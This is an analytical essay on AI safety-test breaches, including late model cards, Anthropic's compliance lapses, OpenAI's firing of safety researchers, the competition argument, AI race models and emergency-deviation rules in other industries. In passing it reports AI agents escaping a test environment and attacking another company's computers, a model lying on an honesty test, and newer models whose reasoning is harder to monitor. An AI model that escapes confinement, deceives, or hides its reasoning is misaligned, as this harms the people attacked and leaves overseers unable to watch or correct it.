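A company can also finish its safety tests but publish the results late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in late March 2025 without the usual model card, which describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) found that there was still no card on 9 April. Google published one later that month.

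Google had promised at the White House in July 2023 to publish such reports for every major public release more powerful than existing models. It made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A Google spokesperson said the company had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that the report was "forthcoming".

Google told reporters on 2 April that the card was on its way and kept the model available, so the delay was evidently not an oversight, at least from then on. It is less certain that the delay broke a promise, because the passages that Nolan and Kahn quote describe what a report should contain but set no deadline. The pledges were also made to governments and the public, and were not steps that staff had to complete before a launch. In the invented case, the equivalent would be the evaluator running the full ten-day test but not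 sending anyone the results. That is much less dangerous than stopping on day four, provided that she did run the full test, but outsiders cannot check that without the report.

Like Google, OpenAI was late with its report, publishing the one for its Deep Research model weeks after releasing the model. Critics also found Meta's report on Llama 4 short and lacking in detail. Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI, concluded that the companies were releasing models too quickly in their rush to dominate the field. That is plausible, but a company might also publish late because nobody there considers the report important. The reasons given for the delays are mostly the critics' inference, although the dates are public and easy to check.

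### What Anthropic reported about itself

When Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it disclosed that a first review of its compliance had found a small number of cases where it had not met the full letter of the policy. It had completed one set of tests three days late. It had been unclear about how and where to record changes to some provisional tests. Other tests had left out standard techniques that might have slightly improved the models' performance, so the results may have understated what the models could do. Anthropic judged that these cases had posed minimal risk.

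The confusion about record-keeping looks like an error. The weaker tests were probably errors too, although Anthropic's description doesn't exclude a conscious shortcut. The late tests are harder to classify because Anthropic said it had used the three extra days to improve them, but did not say whether staff knew about the deadline. The delay was a breach if staff knew and decided that better tests were worth it, however sensible their reason, and an error if nobody was keeping track of the date.

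Companies have little reason to invent failures, so these admissions are probably true. But Anthropic chose what to look for, what to publish and how to describe the risk. The failures it listed are minor and mostly procedural, which could mean that it had followed the rest of the policy or that the review had missed something worse. An outside reviewer would have been better able to tell which. Anthropic concluded that it needed to track its compliance better, which should make breaches easier to detect. It also concluded that it needed more flexible rules, under which some of the same conduct would no longer count as a breach.

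### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company says they violated its policies on handling sensitive information. They deny this and believe OpenAI was punishing them for speaking up about safety or for working closely with outside researchers.

All three had been pressing OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning readable. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and investigators read these notes to work out what happened in the Hugging Face hack. Some newer designs do more of the reasoning without writing it down. Understanding AI, a newsletter, notes that OpenAI's own documentation for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model this way. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said he shares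 the general worry but that the company has not gone very far in this direction.

On 1 September the news site The Information published a story about the technique behind Astra, and within weeks OpenAI was investigating a leak. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI suspected three of its researchers of passing details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal chats with the outside researcher to disappear. A week later OpenAI fired all three.

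Balesni said the investigators had named Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped METR study the Hugging Face hack, as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. Balesni, Korbak and Wang say they have never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

The fired OpenAI researchers gave their own accounts in posts on 8 October. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report, quote the posts.

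| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | He was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, so talking to it was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked secrets | He had permission to discuss a proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it |
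| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it straight away |

In a statement of 9 October, which Financial Express printed in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI alleged that the researchers had committed a serious breach of trust beyond anything in their public letter. It also said that it had never dismissed an employee for raising concerns. The company told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI also alleged a pattern of misconduct to Fortune.

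OpenAI has not published the specific violations, and says that it generally keeps employment matters private. It said that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said that it had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox in itself. That could mean that it objected to how she used that access or to something else.

Outsiders can't tell which account is true. Understanding AI points out that if OpenAI had fired people for raising safety concerns, it would have a strong incentive not to admit it. People who had leaked secrets would also have a strong incentive to deny it. To judge the case, someone would need to see the policies, the permission Balesni says he had, and the messages, some of which may no longer exist. Korbak says disappearing messages are a basic security precaution in Silicon Valley. That may be true, but evidence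 that would have cleared the sender can disappear with them.

It would be a mistake to use this case as an example of people breaking rules for a mission. The three safety researchers say they leaked nothing, and OpenAI has not publicly suggested a motive, such as protecting the public. In a post quoted in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Balesni wrote that he believes the company fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI", which is a claim about OpenAI's motive and not an admission that he broke a rule.

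There are safety arguments both for sharing model designs with outside investigators and for withholding them. A rule against sharing designs may be a safety procedure, because a leaked design could help less careful developers catch up. Anthropic is giving METR's staff access similar to an employee's, but it tells its employees not to share model architectures with them. However, outside investigators can't find a danger in something they aren't allowed to see. Staff whose job is to talk to these investigators need to know exactly what they may share, and Korbak has called for clear rules on this.

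The two sides still disagreed in late October. *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well* (Roose and Newton, 2026) summarises Balesni and Korbak's first interview since the dismissals, in which they repeated their claim that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

Wang has also said that they were not the first people whom OpenAI pushed out under suspicious circumstances. According to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, the company dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner had worked on a team responsible for keeping future AI systems under control. Reports at the time did not make clear what information the two had allegedly leaked. These dismissals are at most weak evidence of a pattern, because they could result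 from either often punishing critics or strictly enforcing confidentiality.

Whoever is right, the dismissals may make other staff more cautious. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. OpenAI says it encourages critical debate and forgives mistakes made in good faith. Korbak's evidence is second-hand, and an anonymous survey like the one Boeing gave its certifiers would better show how common the fear is. But as long as employees don't know exactly what the three did wrong, if anything, they can't be sure what would put their own jobs at risk. Some may stay silent, and the public would then hear less about cases like the emails on monitoring, which came out only because employees talked to a newspaper.

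## Does the argument from competition justify a breach?

The executives who turned down extra monitoring at OpenAI reportedly cited a release date. A better defence of cutting safety work short is that a slower launch would let a more dangerous company take the lead. People often use this kind of argument, called advantageous comparison, as an excuse, but it can still be sound, so it deserves an answer on its merits.

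### The argument and who believes it

In the invented case, the evaluator stops a ten-day test on day four because a rival is launching the same week. At its strongest, her argument has four premises:

1. If her company holds back, a less careful rival will take the lead.
2. A disaster is less likely if her company leads.
3. Stopping the test on day four helps her company to lead.
4. The danger this adds is smaller than the danger it removes.

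If all four are true and avoiding a disaster matters most, she makes things worse by finishing the test. Telling her that rules must be followed doesn't refute this argument.

People who run AI companies believe something like the first two premises. Anthropic's policy says that if one developer paused alone, responsible developers would "lose their ability to do safety research", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes stopping AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) of OpenAI makes the related argument that the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly is to build defences against other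 dangerous AI, for example by securing critical computer systems before someone attacks them.

These statements are about how fast to develop AI and what the rules should be, and none of them defends a breach. Pachocki warns that the need for defences must not become "an excuse for recklessness". The evaluator would have to provide her own support for the claims about her test.

### What she would need to know

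To show that a less careful rival will lead, she needs to know how close the rival is, how careful it is and whether it would slow down too. The rival may well be close, since Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Companies also seem to differ in how careful they are. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a rule that Elon Musk's company xAI published in August 2025, which barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on one honesty test. A week later xAI released a model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time on that test, and said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, the watchdog that accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, but outsiders can check the rule and the test result.

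Rivals sometimes slow down. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, and Anthropic announced in November that it would start training its next model at least six weeks late.

The claim that her company's lead makes a disaster less likely needs an estimate of the risk at both companies, and nobody has a reliable one. The breach also weakens the claim, because a company that skips tests to stay ahead becomes more like the rival it is worried about.

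Stopping on day four probably wouldn't help her company much, either. Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial", and six days is a seventh of that. Six days could decide who leads only if the companies were almost level, or if the launch date settled something lasting, such as a large contract. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that building advanced AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. If so, careless rivals will always be better at cutting corners than a careful company that tries to win that way.

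Her claim that the breach adds little danger is the hardest to support, because the best evidence would come from the six days of testing she wants to skip, and she can only guess the results.

### The argument with numbers

Much depends on these estimates. Suppose the risk of disaster is 5 per cent if the careful company leads and 10 per cent if the rival does. If each is equally likely to lead, the overall risk is 7.5 per cent.

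Suppose a breach raises the careful company's chance of leading to 55 per cent. If its own risk after the breach is *r* per cent, the overall risk is 0.55*r* + 0.45 × 10. This is below 7.5 only if *r* is below about 5.45, so the breach reduces the overall risk only if it adds less than about 0.45 percentage points to the company's own risk.

| Situation | Chance that the careful company leads | Its risk | Rival's risk | Overall risk |
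|---|---|---|---|---|
| No breach | 50% | 5% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Breach adds no risk | 55% | 5% | 10% | 7.25% |
| Breach adds 0.45 points | 55% | 5.45% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Breach adds 1 point | 55% | 6% | 10% | 7.8% |
| Breach adds 0.45 points and the rival cuts corners too | 50% | 5.45% | 11% | 8.2% |

How much risk a breach can justifiably add depends on how much it improves the company's odds of leading and how much more dangerous the rival is. If skipping six days of tests improves the odds by one point instead of five, the breach can add only about 0.1 points of risk. If the improvement is five points but the rival's risk is 50 per cent instead of 10, the breach can add about 4 points. The argument can therefore work in principle when the rival is reckless and the breach substantially improves the company's odds.

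Nobody can measure the risk of a disaster to within half a percentage point. With the original numbers, the breach is worthwhile if it raises the company's risk to 5.2 per cent but harmful if the risk rises to 5.8 per cent. An evaluator who can't tell these figures apart doesn't know whether she is making the world safer, and if she wants to launch, she will probably favour the lower one.

In the last row of the table, which is worse for her argument, the rival responds by cutting corners. The odds return to even, the rival's risk rises to 11 per cent, and the overall risk is about 8.2 per cent. Even if her breach had added no risk, the overall risk would be 8 per cent, which is still higher than if she had finished the test. On these numbers, a breach that adds no risk itself is worthwhile only if the chance of such a response is below one in three.

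Even if the rival doesn't know about her breach, it can see the launch date and may respond to that. Its managers may assume that her company ran every test and still finished early, and ask their own staff why they can't do the same.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how such responses can build on each other. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

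A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ* on average. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of *ε*, so it loses *ε*/*n* on average. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If *µ*/(*en*) is 1 or more, every team chooses total safety.

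For example, let *µ* be 1, so that the difference between the most and least capable team matters as much as the difference between full precautions and none. Two teams with maximum enmity each choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster. With five such teams, the chance is 80 per cent. But if two teams have an enmity of only 0.5, both take full precautions. The model is too simple for these figures to be forecasts. For instance, it has one winner and one moment of choice, and it counts only a disaster that the winner causes.

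In the model, teams cut corners because they want to win, whereas the evaluator says she only wants to prevent a disaster. That would put her enmity at 0, and teams with no enmity take full precautions as long as they don't expect each other to be less careful. If she thinks a disaster is more likely if the rival wins, she has a reason to cut corners without any ill will, and so do the rival's staff if they think the same about her company. Mutual distrust can therefore produce the same race as enmity, even though at most one side can be right that it is the safer one.

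Other models differ on whether fear of a disaster would stop the race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players keep racing however large the catastrophe is. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing. These results depend heavily on the models' assumptions, so the models are better for understanding how a race could develop than for predicting one. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested human participants in a simplified race and found that falling behind made them act less safely. If people at AI companies react in the same way, a breach that puts a rival behind is likely to make the rival less careful.

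### Changing the rule instead of breaking it

The evaluator's argument could also be used to justify a breach at almost every launch, because if the leading companies are usually a few months apart, a rival will nearly always be close behind. Her argument supports a shorter test, and she could make it to the people with authority to change the rule. If she signs the form instead, they will decide whether to launch while believing that the test ran for ten days.

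In February 2026, Anthropic openly dropped its pledge to pause development if it couldn't make its models safe enough. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member as saying the company would no longer tie itself "to the mast".

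Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial hadn't shown that the risk was high either. Governments had been slow to act. And one company might not be able to put in place some of the safeguards that the old policy would have required for later models. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

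Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. If one test result can halt a company while its rivals continue, the people running the test have a strong motive to find the model safe. A weaker rule might lead to more honest testing. This is a good argument for changing a rule that nobody would follow under pressure, but it could also justify dropping any rule that seriously hinders a company.

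The change did not surprise critics. Gallagher notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors who fund expensive training runs wouldn't accept limits on their returns. She thinks Anthropic's policy failed because its requirements applied only to Anthropic. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*, a critical essay, examines how far the company had broken its promises.

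Whether competition justifies a breach depends partly on what the old pledge meant. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that bringing about a substantial voluntary pause was "not a core goal" of the original policy. Commenters on his post argued about an earlier text on such commitments, which said that developers would delay if needed to get safeguards ready in time. One thought it would be odd to read this as including the exception "unless other groups are not also delaying". That seems right to me as a reading of the text, since such an important condition should have been stated.

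Nine months later, Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for anyone else. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued, which will make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but the rise is some evidence against the view that investors punish every delay. If the company could accept a six-week delay, it could probably also accept the six days that the evaluator wants to save.

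OpenAI kept its rule, but since April 2025 its framework has allowed an exception when a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, check how an adjustment would affect overall risk, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The exception could still lower standards a long way. If every company may drop to just above the least careful one, that company effectively sets the standard for the rest. The clause also fits poorly with a 2026 statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

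### Limits for every company

The argument from competition rests on the assumption that the rival's behaviour is fixed. If both companies could agree to be more careful, neither would have to choose between safety and the lead. In the worked example, an agreement that cut each company's risk by a quarter of a percentage point would lower the overall risk to 7.25 per cent, the same level a breach would achieve if it added no risk and provoked no response.

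Amodei called for this kind of coordination in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* summarises his proposals as independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination between governments and industry, and international cooperation. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported him. Critics worried that tighter rules could restrict competition and give established companies more influence over the standards.

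In his second essay, in November, Amodei argued that voluntary steps would not be enough and that the requirements had to become law. One of his proposals would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help improve future models. Anthropic has begun a voluntary wait of 14 days, less than a quarter of what it would accept if its rivals had to do the same. The difference shows how much competition may reduce safety precautions.

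Pachocki proposed shared limits on 22 November. He wants developers to measure their models' perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A lower score means better predictions and usually a more capable model. Developers would commit not to go below an agreed score until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports OpenAI's published perplexity figures on a logarithmic scale. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A newer model began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, and OpenAI expects further major abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7. A perplexity limit could therefore apply before a company builds the dangerous model, whereas the evaluator's test starts after the model exists and the launch date is set.

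The proposal has serious gaps. Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start, and reports at the time mentioned no other developer that had agreed to it. He acknowledged that companies use different data to calculate the score, and that step-by-step reasoning can make a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief also objected that different companies' scores are not directly comparable. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still build a more dangerous model than its rivals have.

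Publishing the scores could also affect the race. Pachocki accepted that they give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared standards mattered more. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is safest when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Real companies already know a good deal about their own capability, so they can only choose whether to share that knowledge. For two teams with *µ* = 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the model gives a 56 per cent chance of disaster if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if everyone knows everyone's. When capability matters more or enmity is at its maximum, sharing can increase the danger. Sharing is therefore more likely to help between companies that already trust each other to some extent.

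On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, asked other leading developers to join them in committing not to build superintelligence in a way that gives up human control. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive cost of its September pause as a reason for common standards. Like the evaluator, OpenAI argued from competition, but it did so to ask for rules that bind everyone rather than to justify breaking one.

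She can't negotiate an agreement between companies on day four. But any agreement would depend partly on evaluators like her, because a rival can't watch her run the test and has to rely on the form she signs or on someone who checks it. If companies learn that evaluators sign for tests they haven't finished, each has less reason to believe the others are keeping to the limits and more reason to cut its own tests short.

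## When is departing from a safety procedure warranted?

Even if competition rarely justifies breaking a safety procedure, departing from one is sometimes warranted. The people who write procedures can't foresee every situation, and following a procedure sometimes does more harm than departing from it.

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel distinguishes "work as imagined" by managers and procedure writers from "work as done". He argues that the two always differ, because workers' time, tools and conditions never quite match what the procedure writers assumed. Workers make small adjustments to compensate. In Hollnagel's view, these adjustments are why work usually goes well and why it sometimes goes badly.

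In a 2003 paper, *Failure to Adapt or Adaptations That Fail*, the accident researcher Sidney Dekker described two mistakes people make with procedures. They may stick to a procedure that no longer suits the situation, or change it without knowing enough for the change to work. Demanding stricter compliance after every accident makes the first mistake more likely, and telling people to use their judgement makes the second more likely. Dekker recommended finding out why practice differs from the written procedure and training people to judge when to adapt.

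One of his examples is Swissair Flight 111, which caught fire near Nova Scotia in 1998. The first officer wanted to get down quickly, while the captain kept working through the checklists. The plane crashed into the sea, killing all 229 people. The case shows how a checklist can slow an urgent response, but abandoning it would probably not have saved anyone. Canadian investigators later calculated that the plane couldn't have reached the airport in time even if the crew had started down at once.

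Hollnagel and Dekker explain why people depart from procedures, but a common departure isn't necessarily a warranted one. This also applies to "pro-social rule breaking", a term the management scholar Elizabeth Morrison introduced in *Doing the Job Well* (2006) for deliberately breaking a rule still in force, mainly to help the organisation or the people it affects. The people she interviewed did this to work more efficiently, help a colleague or serve customers better. In *Breaking rules for the right reasons* (2012), Dahling, Chau and colleagues report that about 64 per cent of participants in one of Morrison's studies could give an example of their own pro-social rule breaking.

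The hypothetical evaluator's breach would count as pro-social if she mainly wanted to help her company or the public. But the term describes her motive and doesn't show that she was right. In a survey of 211 students with jobs, Dahling and colleagues found that those who broke more rules for good reasons also tended to do more things like wasting materials or starting arguments, with a correlation of 0.54. Their supervisors rated their work slightly lower. The students were mostly in their early twenties and worked part-time, so they may not resemble safety staff. Still, the survey gives no reason to think well-meaning rule-breakers are especially careful.

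### Three rules for emergencies

Some dangerous industries have written down when people may depart from the rules. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* allows the pilot in command to deviate from the US flight rules in an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, but only as far as needed to meet the emergency. The pilot must send the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a written report if it requests one. The FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015) also requires a pilot who departs from an air traffic control clearance to tell the controllers as soon as possible and get a new clearance.

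The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, proposed a similar power for nuclear plants in 1982, and it became section 50.54(x) of the regulations the following year. A plant may take reasonable action that departs from its licence if the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety and no permitted action that would give adequate protection is immediately apparent. Section 50.54(y) requires approval from at least a licensed senior operator. The NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008) explains that the decision passes to more senior managers if they are available, even if they have no operator's licence. These managers may know less about the reactor and feel more production pressure than the operator.

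However, cost alone doesn't justify using the emergency power. A plant can ask the regulator not to enforce a licence condition that would force a pointless shutdown, but the regulator decides whether to agree. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* describes this process.

At sea, Rule 2(b) of the international collision regulations allows a ship to depart from the other rules when special circumstances make this necessary to avoid immediate danger. Jim Austin notes in *General Prudential Rule* that Rule 2(b) has hardly changed since 1864. Rule 2(a), in the text published by the Irish Statute Book, also holds crews responsible for neglecting any precaution that the circumstances require. A captain who follows the rules into an avoidable collision may therefore be at fault. This means a captain may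 have a duty to depart from the rules, while the rules for pilots and nuclear operators only permit them to do so.

In *Crowley Marine Services Inc. v. Maritrans Inc* (2006), the Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, had to decide how much Rule 2(b) excuses. One evening in January 2002, an oil tanker was overtaking two escort tugs in Puget Sound under a plan that the three captains had agreed by radio. One tug drifted closer to the tanker. The tanker's captain felt uncomfortable and radioed the tug's captain to ask whether he was all right, and the tug's captain said he was. The tanker didn't slow down, and the two vessels collided, causing more than $2 million in damage.

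The trial court held that the agreed plan was a special circumstance, so the rules on overtaking and avoiding collisions didn't apply. The appeals court disagreed, because only immediate danger can justify a departure and an agreement between captains is not a danger. It also cited an earlier ruling that the duty to avoid a collision begins "whenever it is not clearly safe to go on". The standards are deliberately unequal, since a captain must take precautions when merely in doubt but can set the rules aside only in immediate danger.

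| Condition | Pilot | Nuclear plant | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate danger | An in-flight emergency requiring immediate action | An emergency in which the public needs immediate protection | Immediate danger |
| No compliant alternative | Implied | Stated: none that gives adequate protection is immediately apparent | Implied by "necessary" |
| Only as far as needed | Stated | The action must be "reasonable" | Courts have required it |
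| Named authority | The pilot in command | A licensed senior operator or someone more senior | None named |
| Later report | In writing if the FAA requests it | To the NRC within an hour, under a separate rule | None in Rule 2, but courts have put the burden of proof on the ship that departed |

None of these rules makes an exception for good intentions, a rival or a schedule. They also apply where stopping may not be safe, since a plane can't stop in mid-air and a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. An AI company that hasn't finished a test, however, can delay its launch.

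### Stopping a test for two different reasons

The landing of US Airways Flight 1549 on the Hudson River in January 2009 meets all five conditions. The plane hit a flock of geese shortly after take-off from New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The checklist for losing both engines was written for a failure at cruising height, where the crew would have far more time to work through it. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, started the plane's auxiliary power unit almost immediately, although that step came much later in the checklist. The crew had time for only about a third of the checklist before they reached the water, about three and a half minutes after hitting the geese.

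Sullenberger started the plane's auxiliary power unit before the checklist called for it, while his first officer kept working through the other steps. The danger was immediate, and they would never have reached that step if they had followed the order. Sullenberger was the pilot in command, and investigators later used the cockpit recordings to review his actions. They concluded that starting the unit early had helped by keeping the plane's electrical power and flight protections working. All 155 people survived, but his decision would have been just as warranted if the plane had broken up on the water.

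The invented evaluator could also have a good reason to stop a ten-day test on day four. Suppose the model escapes its test environment and starts attacking another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. If she can disconnect it from the network and continue testing, she should, because that would comply with the procedure. If she can't, she should stop the test, tell her managers at once, and record the test as incomplete, so that the model can't launch until someone has completed the full test. Ideally, the company would already have specified in its framework who may halt a test. Leaving this out would be a defect in the framework, but the evaluator should still stop the attack.

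If she stops the same test because a rival is launching that week, she meets none of the conditions. A rival's lead might eventually be dangerous, but the danger isn't immediate, and she could comply by finishing the test or asking for a waiver. Signing the form as complete goes further than any emergency could require, and she has no authority to approve the exception. The false signature also prevents later review by hiding that the test was unfinished.

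The case is harder if criminals are using another company's model to attack hospitals and her model could find the weaknesses first. The danger is then immediate, and ten days may be too long to wait. Even so, the conditions would not allow a launch. The company could instead give the hospitals' security teams supervised access, with approval from someone who has the authority, and finish the test before anyone else gets the model.

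### How often would a sincere belief be right?

A company could drop all these conditions and tell safety staff to deviate whenever they sincerely believe it is justified. Whether this would work depends largely on how rare warranted deviations are.

Suppose 5 per cent of the situations in which staff consider deviating warrant it. Staff recognise 90 per cent of these and wrongly see a justification in 20 per cent of the rest. These assumed figures describe people with fairly good judgement. Out of 1,000 situations, staff recognise 45 of the 50 that warrant a deviation and misjudge 190 of the other 950. They therefore deviate 235 times, and only 45 of those deviations, about 19 per cent, are justified.

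The table shows how the result changes with different assumptions, again for 1,000 situations and with rounded figures.

| Assumption | Justified deviations | Unjustified deviations | Share justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 45 | 190 | 19% |
| Staff recognise every warranted case | 50 | 190 | 21% |
| Staff misjudge only 5% of the rest | 45 | 48 | 49% |
| An equally good colleague must independently agree | 41 | 38 | 52% |
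| Half of all situations warrant deviation | 450 | 100 | 82% |

Getting better at spotting real emergencies barely helps, because most errors come from the far more common situations that aren't emergencies. A colleague's second opinion helps much more, although it also means missing about nine warranted cases instead of five. It would help less if the colleague faced the same launch date and had read the same memo, since the two would tend to make the same mistakes.

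The last row helps explain why regulators can trust pilots with so much discretion. The rule applies only in an emergency, and a large share of emergencies may warrant a deviation. Requiring immediate danger excludes most of the situations that people are likely to misjudge.

In the original example, staff are equally sincere in all 235 cases, so their sincerity can't help anyone tell the 45 from the 190. If staff want to launch, motivated reasoning may also make them do worse than the assumed 20 per cent.

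### When any one of five people can act

The risk of a mistake grows when several people can each act alone. Suppose that releasing a model early would be wrong, but any of five evaluators could release it by signing a form. Each has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that signing is justified. If they judge independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so the chance that at least one signs is about 67 per cent.

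When any one of several people can act alone, the chance that someone acts by mistake grows with the size of the group. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. If each of *N* people independently has a probability *p* of mistakenly acting, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For five people who each have a 20 per cent chance, that is 67 per cent, though it falls towards 20 per cent if they tend to make the same mistakes. The problem arises even if everyone is unbiased and wants what is best for the world, because the person who acts is the one with the most optimistic estimate of the results.

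One of their examples is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off an enormous explosion and at first vowed to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and the colleagues he confided in went on to start Britain's atomic bomb project. His fear was sincere, but he later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak.

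"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes that when several people could each take an action alone, each should become less willing to do so. It calls this the principle of conformity. One way to follow it is to demand stronger evidence when more people could act. In the paper's example, the true value of an action and people's errors in estimating it both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If only one person could act, they should do so whenever their estimate is above zero. If two people could act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four could, above 1.

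A simpler way is to follow an existing rule or group decision while disagreeing with it, which they summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they stopped work on recombinant DNA until they could settle its safety together. The evaluator can do the same by arguing openly for a shorter test while she finishes the long one.

The same arithmetic applies to people who can block something. If any of five reviewers can stop a safe launch, and each has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one will stop it. Companies that give many people a veto should therefore expect needless delays. But they can usually correct a needless delay by completing the review, whereas they may be unable to undo a harmful release.

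### The costs of strict obedience

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply to Bostrom and colleagues, objects that people already feel too much pressure to conform. Dissenters can lose promotions, get sued or go to prison, and most people are loyal to their friends and colleagues. The reply lists people who did a great deal of good by acting alone, including Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 told his superiors that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm.

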